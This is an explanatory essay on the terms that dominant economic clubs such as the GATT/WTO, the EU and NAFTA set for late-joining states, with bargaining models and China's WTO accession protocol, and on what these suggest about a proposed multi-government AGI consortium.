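# Joining late: the terms dominant economic clubs set for new members, and what they suggest about an AGI consortium

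## What it means to join a dominant club late

A few governments often set up an international economic organisation, negotiate its rules and admit other states later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the European Union (EU) and Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, all began this way, and many more states joined over the following decades. Trade lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied what those later states had to accept and how much say they got in return. This research has recently become relevant to AI policy, because some researchers propose that several governments should build advanced AI together, and such a project would also have founders and later members.

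A *club* here is a group of states whose members share benefits that outsiders do not get, or get on worse terms. Suppose, as a simpler case, that six vegetable growers buy a refrigerated lorry together and write down who pays what, who loads on which days and how they settle quarrels. Two years later a seventh grower asks to join. The six are *incumbents*, the members already inside when someone applies. She is a *latecomer*, because she joins after the founders have fixed the rules. Her *accession terms* are what she must accept to get in, such as a joining fee, new crates and the Monday slot that nobody else wanted. Her *outside option* is what she has if she does not join, which is her own small van and the few shops it can reach while her vegetables are fresh.

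Her outside option can change while she is deciding. Each grower who joins the lorry makes it a better supplier for the town's shops and a lone van less worth a shopkeeper's time. This is a *network effect*, in which membership becomes more valuable, or staying out more harmful, as more join. Suppose also that the six would do well without her, and that their success takes away her customers. They then have what the political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls *go-it-alone power*, the ability of some states to gain from a club even if others stay out, while making the others' outside option worse.

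### The GATT and the WTO

The GATT was a 1947 treaty in which governments capped their tariffs and agreed not to discriminate between one another's goods. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (1994), which governments signed at Marrakesh on 15 April 1994 and which came into force on 1 January 1995. WTO rules cover services and intellectual property as well as goods, and members can bring cases against others they think have broken them.

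Founders and latecomers join under different articles of that agreement. Article XI, which the WTO (2021) reprints in its collection of legal texts, covers the original members. These were the governments that were party to the GATT when the WTO began, together with the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU. They had to accept the new agreements and have schedules of commitments on goods and services in place. Everyone else joins under Article XII. *WTO provisions on accession* (2012), an annex to the WTO Secretariat's handbook for applicants, reprints this short article in full. It lets a state, or a customs territory that runs its own trade policy, join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO".

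The article does not limit what those terms may be. *The WTO-Plus Obligations* (Gao and Zheng, 2017) contrasts this open-ended negotiation with entry to other international organisations, and with the position of the GATT parties, which it says became WTO members automatically. Article XI did set conditions for the GATT parties, but none had to bargain for admission. Article XXXIII of the GATT, as the WTO reproduces it, had already let governments join that treaty "on terms to be agreed".

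An applicant goes through two sets of talks at once. According to the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States on the island, the applicant first asks for a working party, which any WTO member may join. The working party compares the applicant's trade and economic policies with WTO rules and points out what should change. Meanwhile, individual members negotiate one to one with the applicant over access to its markets. The results go into a protocol attached to the working party's report, and the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's assembly of all members, votes on them. The General Council acts in the Conference's place between its meetings.

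Formally, a two-thirds majority is enough to approve the terms, but in practice one unhappy incumbent can hold up an application, because "all WTO members must agree on the terms", according to the WTO's *Accessions* page as it stood in 2013. The larger incumbents are also experienced in these talks. When the WTO had 149 members, the US Commerce Department's *WTO Accessions* reported that the United States sat on the working parties for most of the 27 applications then open. The Hinrich Foundation's *Join the trade club* (2018) counts 36 members that had joined by this route by January 2018, compared with more than 120 original members.

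Because each applicant negotiates alone, duties differ from member to member. *Substance of accession negotiations* (2008), a chapter in the Secretariat's handbook, describes how each new member brings its own tariff concessions, limits on farm support and list of service sectors opened to foreigners. Some of these differences are only a matter of degree, since every member has a tariff schedule. A *WTO-plus commitment* is a duty in a member's accession terms that goes beyond what the general WTO agreements require. Gao and Zheng note that trade negotiators have never agreed on exactly which duties count. They also reject the idea that such duties create a second class of member, partly because applicants all negotiate case by case. That argument explains differences among entrants, but whether entrants as a group take on more than founders do is a separate question that can be checked against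 the protocols.

### The European Union

The EU is a union of 27 European states with a single market, a common external tariff and a large body of shared law. The European Commission proposes most of that law, and national ministers in the Council pass it together with the elected European Parliament. Six states founded the EU's forerunner in the 1950s, and every other member has joined since.

Under Article 49 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, any European state that respects the union's founding values and undertakes to promote them may apply to the Council for membership. The Council must approve the application unanimously after consulting the Commission and obtaining the Parliament's consent. The member states and the applicant then agree on the conditions of admission in an accession treaty, which each must ratify under its own constitution. Any member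 state can therefore block an application in the Council, and its parliament or voters may be able to block it again at ratification. The applicant's own voters can also stop it, as Norway's did after Norway and three other states signed the accession treaty of January 1972.

The terms for joining the EU are much more fixed than those for joining the WTO. A new member must adopt the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law and obligations. According to the European Commission's glossary, candidates adapt their institutions, standards and infrastructure to it before entry, over a period that varies in length. The accession treaty covers the date and conditions of entry, any transition periods and the changes needed to the EU's own treaties. *Conditionality* means making entry, or a step towards it, depend on changes in the applicant's policies or institutions. Compliance has long come before membership,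 but the Jacques Delors Institute's *The accession treaty to the European Union* (2026) raises the possibility that geopolitical pressure could reverse the order, with political accession first and full integration later.

Between signing its accession treaty and joining, a country is briefly an "active observer" in EU bodies, where it may speak but not vote, according to the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. Once it is a full member, it votes on new laws and on the next applicant. The United Kingdom, for example, was a latecomer in 1973 and an incumbent two years later, when Greece applied.

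### AGI and the AGI consortium

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. There is no agreed test for it. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of his company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Benchmark results are also open to argument. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

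An *AGI consortium* is a project that several governments own and that holds an effective monopoly on building AGI. A laboratory that governments share but that has rivals at the frontier does not qualify, nor does a single company or state that has got ahead of everyone else. The vagueness of "AGI" complicates this definition, since on Brockman's view a private company has already built it, and the monopoly would have to start from that situation.

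As of early December 2026, no AGI consortium exists, only proposals for one. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes a US-led "Intelsat for AGI", for example. Forethought describes the papers and notes in the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

The closest existing thing to an AGI consortium is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission a few days ago, on 2 December 2026. It is to be a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion behind its first phase, according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. Libnanews' *Intelligence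 artificielle* reports that this includes computing time and engineering help as well as money. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on publicly owned graphics processors.

Several states are to own EFAI through a public consortium that will hold its shares. They are still preparing the consortium, and work should start in the second quarter of 2027. But EFAI has no monopoly and does not claim one. Its founders want open science, and they describe the project as a way to keep talent in Europe and to do research too long-term for private investors. Libnanews reports that the consortium is to be open to other states, but the founders have not yet published the terms for joining.

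Other recent initiatives concern rules or science, with no joint ownership of an AI project:

- In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
- In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI to speed up scientific discovery and to widen researchers' access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).
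- At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit of November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists its four aims: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks, independent assessment, and public benefit.

### Three questions about a latecomer

Discussions of late entry tend to run three questions together, and a state can do badly on one and well on another.

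1. What does it concede at entry?
2. Once inside, can it influence new rules?
3. Can it change the founding rules?

The seventh grower might pay a lot to join, then have an equal vote on whether to buy a second lorry, but be unable to change the formula for sharing costs unless all seven sign.

How much a state concedes at entry depends on what it is compared with. A country that joins the EU today adopts far more law than the six founders accepted in the 1950s. But the founders now live under that same law, so the newcomer's duties may be no heavier than those of current members, though it had no vote on those laws when they were made. WTO-plus commitments, by contrast, can bind a new member without binding existing ones. The comparison also depends on when it is made, since a transition period may delay some of the new member's duties or benefits for several years.

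To influence a club's new rules, a state first needs a vote. A *rule-taker* is a state that applies a club's rules without a vote on them, and some states remain rule-takers for decades without ever becoming members. A vote alone is far from enough for a state to get its way. Where a club decides by majority, a state's influence depends largely on whether it can assemble a *blocking minority*, a share of votes large enough to stop a decision. Where a club decides by consensus, any member can in principle block a decision, though a small state that does so alone may come under heavy pressure.

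The founding rules are usually harder to change, because founders tend to set higher hurdles for amending them than for making everyday decisions. Joining the EU does alter its treaties a little, since Article 49 provides for the "adjustments" that admission entails. Most of these make room for one more member, for instance in the allocation of seats and votes, rather than letting the entrant renegotiate the founding terms. Founders can also plan from the start to revisit those terms by making an *interim arrangement*, a set of terms that expire or must be renegotiated by a set date. Forethought recommends explicitly interim arrangements for a group of democracies that builds AGI.

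### The evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Bargaining theory can show when late entrants should face harder or easier terms, if its assumptions about what states want and know are right. Accession treaties show exactly what a state signed (China's terms at the WTO are the best-known case), but not what it would have signed had it come earlier. Statistical studies compare many entrants and can show whether harder terms go with lateness, size or something else, but latecomers often differ from founders in several ways at once, which makes the causes hard to separate. The record of states that stayed out, or that rushed to join before the terms got worse, gives an idea of how much their governments valued the outside option. Cases in which members renegotiated founding terms can show that it is possible and who had the leverage to force it, but there are few of them. Proposals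 for an AGI consortium show what their designers would offer later members, but not what states would accept, since no government has signed one.

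## Why bargaining theory expects latecomers to pay more

Suppose the seventh vegetable grower earned 100 a week with her small van before the other six began running a lorry together. The town's shops now buy from the six first, so on her own she earns 70. If she joins, she earns 85 after the fee, the new crates and the Monday slot. She joins because 85 is more than 70, but she is 15 a week worse off than before the six made their agreement, even though nobody has threatened her.

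Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) applies this reasoning to states. Many scholars had assumed that an institution states join voluntarily must be *Pareto-improving*, meaning that it leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. According to Cafruny's (2001) review of the book, Gruber blamed this mistake on the two dominant schools of international relations, neoliberalism (which stresses the gains from cooperation) and neorealism (which stresses power).

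### Founders who act alone

The argument has four steps.

1. Some states would gain from a new arrangement even if the others stayed out of it.
2. They go ahead, and their arrangement changes the world for everyone else. The old status quo is no longer available.
3. The others now choose between joining and staying out. They liked the old status quo better than either, but joining is the less bad of the two.
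4. They join without any coercion, and they stay in, because leaving would not bring the old status quo back.

Both of the first two steps have to hold. If the founders cannot manage without a particular state, that state can refuse to join and the status quo continues. If the club does not harm outsiders, they can ignore it. Some clubs even help outsiders. When countries agree to stop polluting a shared sea, neighbours that agreed to nothing also get cleaner water, and they do best by staying out.

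Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, asked whose preferences count most when states design an institution. He pointed to states that are fairly content with the status quo and states that can remove it as an option. Contented states can hold out for better terms, while states that can remove the status quo make holding out much less useful to the others.

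In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a review essay on Gruber's book, Rosecrance (2001) welcomed its account of why states join institutions that they should avoid according to balance-of-power reasoning. But he disagreed with Gruber's explanations of why institutions have grown in number and strength, and why states do less *balancing*, which means combining against a stronger state or bloc instead of joining it.

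The disagreement over balancing matters for a latecomer's terms. In Gruber's four steps, each outsider compares joining with staying out alone. If the states that a club harms can build a rival club, they have a third choice, and the founders have to offer more to bring them in. One small outsider can rarely do this, though several rich ones might. Go-it-alone power is also hard to accept as the only explanation for the growth of institutions, since strong states could act without weak ones long before the 1990s, and something else must have made them want to.

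### Gruber's two cases

Gruber's monetary case is the European Monetary System (EMS), the forerunner of the euro, which began in March 1979. Its central part, the Exchange Rate Mechanism, limited how far members' currencies could move against one another. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, Gruber (1999) argued that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could set up a system without them. Officials in both countries would have preferred to keep floating exchange rates, but once they judged that floating was no longer a real option, they joined to avoid being left behind.

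This fits Italy better than Britain. *Creating Stability* (Aspinwall 2000) recounts that eight of the European Community's nine members joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1979, while Britain stayed out until 1990. Britain therefore spent eleven years in the position that Gruber describes as unviable, and its membership was then very short-lived, according to a working paper by Halevi for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Gruber could reply that Britain did eventually join, but his argument doesn't specify when an outsider should give way, so a long delay can hardly count against it.

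France is also an awkward fit as a founder. Walsh (1994), in *Politics and Exchange Rates*, puts France, Britain and Italy on the same side in the negotiations. All three had dropped out of the Snake, an earlier currency arrangement in which Germany set its own monetary policy and the others had to adjust, and all three wanted the new system to share the burden of adjustment more evenly. By September 1978, Germany clearly would not agree. France and Italy more or less accepted this, but Britain did not. Italy got a wider band for the lira, which let the currency move more, but did not get the larger regional transfers it had asked for.

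The trade case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which took effect in 1994. The United States and Canada had signed a free trade agreement in 1988. In June 1990 Presidents George Bush and Carlos Salinas announced that the United States and Mexico would seek one too. Canada's exporters stood to lose part of the advantage they had just won in the American market, and in February 1991 Canada announced that it would join the talks. Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, concluded that no one bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments into the arrangement, but that they accepted it even though they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it.

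Canada's behaviour follows the four steps closely. Mexico's is harder to interpret, because Mexico asked for the talks. The common view of NAFTA as a product of American expansionism largely leaves out this fact, according to *A Recalculation of Interests*, a chapter on NAFTA and Mexican foreign policy. Salinas also wanted a treaty that would lock in his market reforms, and he gave up the easier treatment that developing countries usually claim. A president who wants to bind his successors may see the stricter obligations as part of the treaty's benefit.

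Gruber could still be right, since a government can apply to a club that it wishes had never existed. Mexico asked for a deal after the United States and Canada had signed theirs. Knowing whether Salinas would have wanted one if they had not would settle the matter, but his public statements are little help. The political scientists Lusztig and James note that in the spring of 1990, while he was exploring free trade with the United States, he took pains to deny it because he feared the reaction at home.

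Although Italy, Mexico and Canada all signed at the start, in Gruber's account they did so after stronger states had decided to form a club with or without them. A state that applies ten years later is in the same position, and it also faces a finished treaty.

### How each entry raises the cost of staying out

In Gruber's argument, the outsider's situation gets worse once, when the founders act, but with network effects it can get worse again each time another state joins. *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (Baldwin, 1993) models this process for trade blocs.

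In the model, trade is cheaper between bloc members than between other countries. Firms outside the bloc therefore sell at a disadvantage in every member's market, and they lobby their governments to join. Each government weighs these firms' support and the country's general welfare against non-economic resistance to membership, such as attachment to sovereignty. The governments that face the least resistance join, which puts the remaining outsiders' firms at a disadvantage in more markets, so those firms lobby harder.

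In an example with invented numbers, a bloc has six members, and five outsiders have resistances to joining of 8, 10, 11.5, 13 and 20. An outsider joins when the pressure to join exceeds its resistance. Each member adds 1 to the pressure, so it starts at 6 and nobody joins. The six then remove more barriers between themselves, and each member now adds 1.5. The pressure rises to 9, and the outsider at 8 joins. With seven members the pressure is 10.5, which brings in the outsider at 10. It then rises to 12, which brings in the outsider at 11.5, and to 13.5, which brings in the outsider at 13. With ten members it reaches 15, and the outsider at 20 stays out. Removing barriers would have brought in only one outsider by itself, and the other three joined because earlier entrants had raised the pressure.

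Baldwin thought something like this was happening in Europe as he wrote. In 1985 the Community's leaders decided to create a single market, mainly for political reasons. Exporters in the neighbouring states of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) feared they would lose sales. Their governments tried a halfway arrangement, the European Economic Area, but soon turned to full membership. Austria decided to apply in 1989 and Sweden in 1991. Finland and Norway, which depended heavily on the Swedish market, applied in 1992, as did Switzerland. On average, the Community and EFTA markets together took three-quarters of EFTA members' exports, so a state left outside an enlarged Community would have been at a disadvantage in the markets that bought most of its exports.

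These states were ready to pay. Baldwin cites an estimate that the EFTA countries would together contribute about 3.5 billion ecu (the Community's unit of account) a year more to the Community's budget than they received. They would also have to open their farm and service markets much further than the proposals in the GATT's stalled Uruguay Round required.

Part of Baldwin's explanation is that firms lobby harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If a treaty opens a new market, the profits attract competitors, who then reduce them. A firm that has spent heavily on products and brands cannot recover that money. If a neighbouring bloc threatens half the profits from that investment, the firm will spend up to that amount lobbying for its country to join.

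Baldwin's model assumes an open club that admits anyone who asks, which he admitted "does quite a bit of violence to the reality of EC politics". The model can therefore explain why outsiders seek to join, and Baldwin and Rieder later tested whether they did in *A Test of Endogenous Trade Bloc Formation Theory on EU Data*, but the terms of entry have to be worked out separately.

### What the entrant pays

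Let the club have *n* members, and measure all payoffs relative to a world with no club, which is worth 0 to the applicant.

- *b* is what each member adds to the value of belonging.
- *d* is what each member adds to the cost of staying out.
- *g* is what the incumbents together gain from the entry itself, such as a new market or a useful ally.
- *t* is the concession, which the entrant gives up and the incumbents receive. If *t* is negative, the club pays the entrant.

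Inside the club the applicant has *bn* − *t*. Outside it has −*dn*. By joining, then, it gains (*b* + *d*)*n* − *t*. The incumbents gain *g* + *t*. If the two sides have equal bargaining strength they split the total gain equally, so that

(*b* + *d*)*n* − *t* = *g* + *t*

and therefore

*t* = ((*b* + *d*)*n* − *g*) / 2.

With *b* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, an applicant receives 1.25 for joining a club of five but pays 10 to join a club of twenty. Applicants start paying once the club has seven members, and each additional member raises the payment by 0.75. Two-thirds of that increase comes from the greater value of belonging and one-third from the greater harm of staying out.

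| Case | *b* | *d* | *n* | *g* | Concession *t* | Entrant if it joins | Entrant if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early entrant | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | −1.25 | 6.25 | −2.5 |
| Late entrant | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Late entrant the club needs | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | −5 | 25 | −10 |
| Late entrant to a more harmful club | 0.2 | 1.3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | −6 | −26 |

The late entrant in the second row pays far more than the early one but ends up with 10 instead of 6.25, because it joins a more valuable club. It is fairer to compare it with the early entrant once that club has also grown to twenty other members. The early entrant then has 20 from membership plus the 1.25 it received on entry, or 21.25 in all. Waiting therefore leaves the latecomer 11.25 worse off, which is the difference between the two concessions.

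The formula does not include time. A latecomer pays more only because *n* has grown, so a state that waited ten years while nobody else joined would pay what it would have paid at the start. In practice, *g* may also shrink as the club grows. A seventh grower helps to fill the lorry, but a twentieth may be no help.

In the third row, the applicant's outside option is as bad as the ordinary latecomer's, but the incumbents would gain 40 from its entry instead of 10, so they pay it 5 to join. If its entry would instead leave the incumbents 10 worse off, because its firms compete with theirs, then *g* is −10 and the concession rises to 20. Size alone therefore does not guarantee good terms. A large economy offers the incumbents' exporters a large market but may also threaten their producers, and *g* is the net effect.

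An applicant's importance to the club gets it better terms only if it can make counter-offers, wait, or go elsewhere. Suppose instead that the incumbents make one final offer, which the applicant can only accept or refuse. They will then demand a concession of almost (*b* + *d*)*n*, which leaves it barely better off than outside. For a club of twenty, that concession is almost 30, whether *g* is 10 or 40.

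The club in the last row of the table is Gruber's. Here *d* is much larger than *b*, so the club helps its members a little and harms outsiders a lot. The applicant joins because −6 is better than −26, but it was better off at 0, before the club existed. It concedes 10, the same as the applicant in the second row, because with *n* and *g* the same, the concession depends only on the sum of *b* and *d*. Readers of a treaty that listed exactly what each state conceded could not tell that the second-row applicant had gained from the club and the last-row applicant had lost.

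### Concessions that incumbents save for later

The argument so far assumes that the benefits of membership are fixed before the applicant arrives, but incumbents can also arrange their earlier deals with later applicants in mind. *Gradualism in the GATT* (Chan, 2019) models this for tariffs, building on work by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger, who call it *forward manipulation*.

In Chan's model, country A trades with B and C and bargains with B first. The GATT's most-favoured-nation rule obliges A to give every partner the lowest tariff it gives to any. If A cut its tariff in the deal with B, C would get the same cut and keep it even after turning down A's later offer. So A keeps its tariff high at first and gets B to lower its own by offering something else in return, which is money in the model and other trade concessions in practice. C then faces A's high tariff if its talks with A fail,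 so it gives more to get that tariff lowered, and A and B share the proceeds.

The result still holds in versions with more countries, or with countries of unequal size or bargaining power. It weakens when the first deal has to last for some time before the next, when there is a limit on how much A can pay B, or when the talks are fairly likely to collapse. In those cases, A makes part of its tariff cut early.

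Chan uses the model to explain why the early GATT rounds achieved so little. Governments bargained item by item in the four rounds from 1949 to 1961, which together cut tariffs by only 14%. In the next two rounds they applied a formula across the board and cut tariffs by 38% and 33%. Item-by-item talks are also slow for simpler reasons, so these figures do not show that governments were holding back concessions for later rounds. But John Evans, a former member of the American delegation, gave some direct testimony that they knew the value of doing so when he remarked that a country's tariff "has value as bargaining counter in future rounds".

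In this model, incumbents weaken their bargaining position when they give benefits to outsiders. Outsiders will not make concessions for a benefit they already enjoy without joining, so (*b* + *d*)*n* is smaller. Incumbents who expect more applicants therefore have a reason to withhold benefits until the applicants have signed.

### Who has to approve the entrant

The formula treats the incumbents as one bargainer, but in the EU, and in practice at the WTO, a single member can hold up an application. A weak member can use this veto to extract payments from stronger members that want the enlargement, so it is not obvious why powerful founders accept it. Most explanations have been that they do so because unanimity makes an institution more legitimate.

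Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, showed formally that a unanimity rule can also benefit all the incumbents, because it can lead a candidate to reform more than it might have needed to. The candidate does not know how much reform the most reluctant member will insist on, so if membership is valuable enough, it reforms more to be safe.

A higher value of membership can make it worthwhile for a candidate to reform more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose modest reforms cost the candidate 2 and have an even chance of satisfying every member, while ambitious reforms cost 7 and are certain to. In the club of five above, membership is worth (*b* + *d*)*n* = 7.5 to the candidate. Modest reforms then bring it 1.75 on average after costs and ambitious ones 0.5, so it chooses modest reforms and risks a veto. In the club of twenty,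 membership is worth 30. Modest reforms bring 13 on average and ambitious ones 23, so it chooses ambitious reforms. Under the same veto rule, each candidate therefore reforms more as the club grows, without any incumbent having to ask.

A more lenient rule, such as a majority vote, makes the most reluctant member's opinion matter less, so the candidate can do less to get in. The effect also disappears if the candidate knows exactly what each member will accept, because it will then do only that. Powerful founders should therefore prefer unanimity when candidates are eager to join but unsure what members will accept, and when weaker members ask little for their votes.

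Strict entry rules can also serve to keep out unsuitable members. In *Not letting 'bad apples' spoil the bunch*, Kaoutzanis, Poast and Urpelainen (2016) linked strict rules to this aim in the organisations that democratising states set up to help solve their problems at home and abroad. A demanding entry test may therefore be weak evidence that incumbents want concessions. An applicant that already met the standard would have to give up almost nothing to pass, however late it applied.

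### Unknown quantities and domestic politics

Nobody can read *b*, *d* or *g* off an accession treaty, because each compares what happened with something that did not, such as the same country staying out or the club never forming. The people who know most about these values also have reason to mislead. An applicant does better if the incumbents think it can manage without them, and the incumbents do better if the applicant thinks they hardly care whether it joins. The models predict that a larger club, a worse outside option or a less useful entrant should each mean harder terms, other things being equal, but they don't predict how much harder.

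It is also unclear what belongs in *t*. The formula counts every concession as a loss to the entrant, but groups within a country have different interests. Salinas wanted some of the obligations that NAFTA placed on Mexico. According to an explanation that Aspinwall reports, the EMS helped Italian politicians carry out unpopular anti-inflation policies without taking all the blame. A government can gain from accepting an obligation that hurts the country's workers or farmers.

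The EMS also shows how much domestic politics can matter when economic stakes are similar. By Walsh's figures, trade with the Community in 1979 came to 19.4% of national income in France, 20.1% in Britain and 20.8% in Italy, yet the three countries made different choices. Walsh attributes this partly to finance. French and Italian firms relied on bank loans, so banks shared industry's wish for stable exchange rates, while British banks and firms had separate interests. He attributes Italy's wider band to its unstable governments, which could not count on lasting long enough to see painful policies through.

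Aspinwall disagrees, arguing that centrist governments joined and that Britain's institutions gave more influence to parties and factions further from the centre. Prime Minister James Callaghan at first supported joining but reversed his position to hold his minority government together. A formula with one payoff per country leaves out these domestic divisions.

Baldwin does allow for this with his resistance term, which has to cover cases like Switzerland, where the government applied to join the Community but voters then rejected even the European Economic Area in a referendum, in effect overturning the application. But unless someone measures resistance separately, it can explain any outcome after the event, because we can always infer that a state that joined had little resistance and one that stayed out had a lot.

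The formula also leaves out legitimacy. In the formula, a concession ends once the entrant has made it, but members go on living with the terms, and a government or electorate that thinks them unfair may later try to change them or leave. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, used this to explain why founders who could dictate every detail often leave the terms partly open. The usual explanation is that founders cannot foresee everything. Gruber suggested that they are also protecting the club from future opponents, who may include their own successors in office, because members that can soften the terms from inside have less reason to attack the whole arrangement. The rules of the EMS, for instance, allowed governments to reset their exchange rates from time to time.

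## What China and later applicants accepted to enter the WTO

China joined the WTO in December 2001 with much less room to soften its terms from inside than members of the EMS had. Like any member, it can renegotiate its tariffs. But it also accepted special rules of conduct that are now part of the WTO treaty, and changing those would require the slow and difficult procedure for amending the treaty. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) compares each of these rules with what other members owe.

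### Fifteen years of talks

China was an original party to the GATT, and in 1986 it applied to resume its membership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*. A working party began examining the application in March 1987 but had not finished when the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995. In December of that year China applied again, under Article XII. *WTO accession produces wide-ranging dividends* (Chen, 2019) recalls a later remark by China's prime minister, Zhu Rongji, that the 15 years of negotiations had turned "black hair" grey. If the talks had ended before the WTO replaced the GATT, China could have entered the WTO as an original member. It would probably still have faced some special terms, because the GATT had already set special rules for Poland, Romania and Hungary, which had centrally planned economies when they joined.

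Throughout the talks, China's access to the American market depended on a yearly decision in Washington. Under the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974, the United States could give China normal tariff treatment only if China allowed free emigration or the president waived that condition for another year. China first received this treatment in February 1980, and the renewals attracted little attention for most of that decade. After 1989, opponents in Congress repeatedly tried to block them. As late as July 2001, the House of Representatives voted on a resolution to end China's status and rejected it by 259 to 169. China kept its status every time, but American tariffs on countries without it were far higher, so anyone building a factory in China to supply American shops had to consider the risk that China would lose it.

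WTO membership offered China an escape from yearly conditions on its trade status with the United States, because members owe one another normal treatment without such conditions. The United States could still have refused by invoking a clause that lets a member decline WTO relations with a newcomer. Instead, a law enacted in October 2000 authorised permanent normal status once China had joined, and the president granted it on 27 December 2001. This disadvantage of staying out differs from the kind that gives founders go-it-alone power, because it came from an American law twenty years older than the WTO, and the WTO offered protection from it.

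The United States and China agreed on terms in November 1999, but the GAO's *World Trade Organization* (2000) reported four months later that the wider negotiations were incomplete. Thirty-seven members had asked for bilateral deals, and Mexico signed the last of them in September 2001. Qin found that the final treaty copied the protocol language of the November 1999 agreement almost word for word, so rules the United States had negotiated became China's obligations to all members.

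Ministers approved China's entry at Doha on 10 November 2001. They did not vote because no member objected, Williams reported for Agence France-Presse. China became the 143rd member a month later, according to *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization*, a summary from the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

### What the China Protocol contains

By the time Qin wrote, 16 governments had joined the WTO under Article XII. Fifteen had signed a standard protocol whose main text was at most two pages long. China's protocol has 11 pages of main text and nine annexes, and it also makes 143 of the 343 paragraphs in the working party's report legally binding.

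The difference is smaller than the page count suggests. The other entrants' protocols also incorporated paragraphs from their working party reports, and many of China's paragraphs only confirm that it will follow rules that bind every member. In others, China gives up the extra time that developing countries usually get, such as the right to keep export subsidies until 2003. Qin excluded these paragraphs and sorted the WTO-plus commitments into seven areas.

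| Area | General WTO rules | What China accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish trade measures; answer other members' questions in limited cases | Allow time for comment on nearly all trade laws; answer any person, firm or member, usually within 30 days; translate every trade measure into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of its taking effect |
| Judicial review | Provide impartial review of official decisions, with exemptions for members whose legal systems do not fit | Always allow an appeal to a court, and give written reasons |
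| Uniform administration | Take reasonable measures to make local governments comply | Annul local rules that conflict with WTO duties; run a complaints system for firms and individuals |
| National treatment | Treat imported goods, foreign firms in listed services and foreign owners of intellectual property no worse than domestic ones | Extend this to foreign firms' production in China, including the prices they pay for energy and transport, and to the right to import and export |
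| Foreign investment | Drop conditions that distort trade in goods, such as local-content quotas | Drop performance requirements of any kind, including technology transfer, and approve investments even where they compete with Chinese suppliers |
| Market economy | No particular economic system | Let markets set prices, apart from a short list; stay out of the commercial decisions of state firms |
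| Review of compliance | A general review of trade policy every two, four or six years, which members cannot use to enforce duties | A review in each of the first eight years and a final one by the tenth |

Some of these commitments governed details of China's domestic economy. China agreed to let markets set prices, with listed exceptions that included silkworm cocoons and entrance fees at tourist sites. Before joining, it allowed only about 35,000 Chinese companies to import and export. It promised to extend that right to all enterprises within three years, except for trade in goods such as grain and oil, which it reserved for state traders. Its investment commitments covered a subject on which WTO members had tried and failed to agree among themselves.

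The burden of a commitment depends on the country that takes it on. Qin pointed out that the market-economy promises do not necessarily ask more of China than of members that already had market economies. A founder with free prices would lose little by promising to keep them, although, unlike China, it remains free to bring back controls. The translation duty would burden almost any government whose laws are in another language. Qin thought China was almost certain to breach it, because more than 20 national bodies and many local ones issued trade rules. A term like this puts the entrant at a disadvantage even if it does its best to comply, since any incumbent can accuse it of breaking its promises.

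Other entrants had taken on WTO-plus commitments too. Of the 15 besides China, 14 agreed to join, or to open talks on joining, the Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the WTO members that choose to sign it. Ten promised to make local governments follow WTO rules, and eleven promised to report on privatisation, which the general rules don't cover. So entrants as a group took on more than founders had to, and Gao and Zheng's point about case-by-case bargaining doesn't change that.

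### Terms that set China apart

Some of China's terms, which Qin called "WTO-minus", weakened the protection that WTO rules gave it. The most important concern *dumping*, which means selling abroad below the price charged at home. An importing country that finds dumping may add a duty to make up the difference. Section 15 of the treaty text in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) let importing countries ignore Chinese home prices unless the producers could "clearly show" that market conditions prevailed in their industry.

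Suppose a Chinese factory sells bicycles for $95 at home and $100 abroad. Under the ordinary method, this is not dumping. But if the importing country disregards the $95 and uses the price of similar bicycles in a third country, say $140, it finds a dumping margin of $40 per bicycle and can charge a duty of up to that amount. Section 15 also let importing countries use benchmarks from outside China when measuring subsidies.

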